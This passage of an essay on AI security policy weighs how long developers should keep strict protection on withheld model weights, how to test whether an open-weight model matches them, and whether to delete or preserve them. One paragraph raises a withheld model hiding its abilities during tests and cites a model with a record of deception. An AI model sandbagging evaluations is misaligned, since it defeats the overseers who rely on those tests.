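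Relaxing security after two years might be reasonable for an ordinary model in an open race, since followers have recently needed about 4 to 10 months to match such models. The same schedule could fail badly under a coordinated pause, where plausible catch-up times range from two to six years. Even in an open race, the model may turn out to be unusually hard to match, and a developer following the schedule would still relax security.

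Constant protection avoids these mistakes, and it may cost less than it seems to. Much of the cost of strong security comes at the start, when the developer builds facilities and sets up isolated computers, and taking one old model out of that system doesn't recover the money. If leaving the model there costs only 0.01 units a month and still lowers the hazard by 1.5 percentage points, protection is worth its cost until the damage from a theft falls below about 0.7 units. Residual damage of 2 units would justify protecting the model for as long as that damage lasts.

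Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, so it may soon be in this position. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains frontier models in clusters cut off from the internet. It did this to contain the models, but it would also make the weights harder for an outsider to copy. A developer that no longer needs an old model can go further and move the weights to storage with no network connection. This could make them safer in the fifth year than in the first, at a lower cost.

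But secure computers and experienced security staff are scarce. Suppose stealing an old model would now cause 2 units of damage, while stealing a new one would cause 14. If the same security effort would reduce the chance of theft equally for either model, moving it from the old model to the new one would prevent seven times as much damage. Strict protection can also keep out people who should have access, such as software companies that would use the model to repair flaws.

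The third approach is to keep protection high until tests show that an equal model is freely available. The tests have to compare the abilities that made the developer withhold the model, since an overall score can hide important differences. For example, Kimi K3 succeeded in a simulated network attack but trailed the leading models by a wide margin on ExploitBench, so its success would have been a poor reason to relax the protection of a model like Mythos Preview.

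The equal model must also be one that anyone can download, because a rival's paid service comes with controls. Testers should give both models the best available tools and fine-tuning, because a thief could improve the stolen weights in the same way. They should also compare what the models cost to run, because an open-weight model that needs a hundred times as many attempts to succeed may not be an equal for a gang with a small budget.

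Showing that two models are equal takes many more attempts than showing that one is far ahead. If both succeed in about half of their attempts, testers would need roughly 300 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of confirming that the open-weight model's success rate is no more than 10 percentage points lower. AISI used 10 in its published results. It estimated that an attempt with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so 300 attempts would cost about $14,000. A larger model would cost more to test, but still far less than it cost to train.

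Tests can still mislead if the withheld model hides some of its abilities, making an open-weight model look like its equal when it isn't. This is a real concern for a model with a record of deception, such as GPT-6.1 Astra. The developer also has a financial reason to find that an old model no longer needs guarding, so outside testers should check the conclusion.

### Which mistake is worse?

Suppose the developer must choose at the start whether to keep the extra protection for 5.6 months or 55 months. Based on the totals given earlier, if it chooses 55 months and the rival is fast, it loses 3.3 units compared with the better choice. If it chooses 5.6 months and the rival is slow, it loses 10.4. By this rough comparison, it should choose the longer period if it thinks the chance of a slow rival is above about 24%.

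Some mistakes are also easier to correct than others. If the developer guards an obsolete model for a year too long, it wastes at most 1.2 units and can then stop. If it drops the extra protection for a year by mistake, the chance of a theft during that year rises from about 6% to 21%, and restoring the protection afterwards won't recover a stolen copy.

This favours keeping protection high until there is good evidence for lowering it, though not regardless of the burden. A developer could still review each model on a schedule. Anthropic, for example, could do so with its risk reports, every three to six months. At each review, the developer would test the best open-weight models against the withheld one and lower protection only if one of them matched it on every dangerous ability. In a coordinated pause with no new open-weight models, the result might stay the same for years, and each review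 would take little work.

The test would be too strict for a developer whose only likely thief is a rival that already has an equal model, because waiting for a free copy would then achieve little. But few developers can be that confident about who might attack them, and a thief can pass the weights to someone else.

### What should stay protected

When a developer lowers the protection of the old weights, several other things may still be worth stealing:

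- **Newer models.** Each model trained during the hold has its own catch-up date. So does an improved version of the withheld model, even if the original has become ordinary.
- **Research records.** A list of failed experiments can save a rival months of work, and the records may describe methods that the developer will use for years.
- **Training code and settings.** One wrong setting can make a good method look useless, as happened with the older training algorithm that DeepSeek tested.
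- **Training data and saved answers.** A rival could use the withheld model's written reasoning for distillation without ever having the weights.
- **Records of weaknesses.** Instructions for getting round the old model's safeguards may also work on related models that the company still sells.

Developers have started to treat some of their training methods as assets to protect. In October 2024 Anthropic published plans to restrict employees' access to training techniques and settings as well as to weights. Mathur reports that the company now intends to move more of its research into secure environments to protect its algorithmic secrets.

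If the newest model has the same design as the old one, the developer should either keep guarding the old weights or accept that a thief may learn something about the newer model from them. The developer should also move the old weights out of the secure system before relaxing the rules for them. Otherwise, someone with easy access to the old model might be able to reach the new one from the same computers.

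### Deleting or preserving the weights

Deleting the weights ends the risk of future theft and the cost of guarding them, but it does nothing about a copy already stolen. The developer also has to find every copy, including backups and any that its partners hold.

Deletion is also permanent, but the developer can regain most of the ability if it keeps the code and data. By the estimate used earlier, the cost of training a model of a given ability falls by about three quarters each year, so a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $1.6 million to replace after three years. The replacement wouldn't be identical, so it would be of limited use to researchers studying why the original behaved as it did. A thief who stole the code and data could also train a replacement.

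Anthropic limited its freedom to delete model weights in November 2025, when it promised to preserve those of every model it had released to the public, and of future models that it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models and possible harm to the models themselves. The promise could therefore cover a withheld model that Anthropic's staff rely on.

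Such a promise makes low hazards much more important. At a hazard of 0.5% a month, the chance of a theft over 20 years is 70%. To keep that chance below 10%, the developer would need a hazard of about 0.04% a month, a fiftieth of the 2% in the original example. The developer probably couldn't achieve that for weights in daily use, but it might be possible for an encrypted copy in offline storage. The developer could divide the key among five people so that any three of them could restore the model but no two could steal it.

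A developer can lower the risk of theft by deleting extra copies of a model, since one copy is enough to preserve it. If five sites each hold a copy and each has a theft hazard of 0.4% a month, the combined hazard is about 2% a month. Deleting four copies cuts it to 0.4%.
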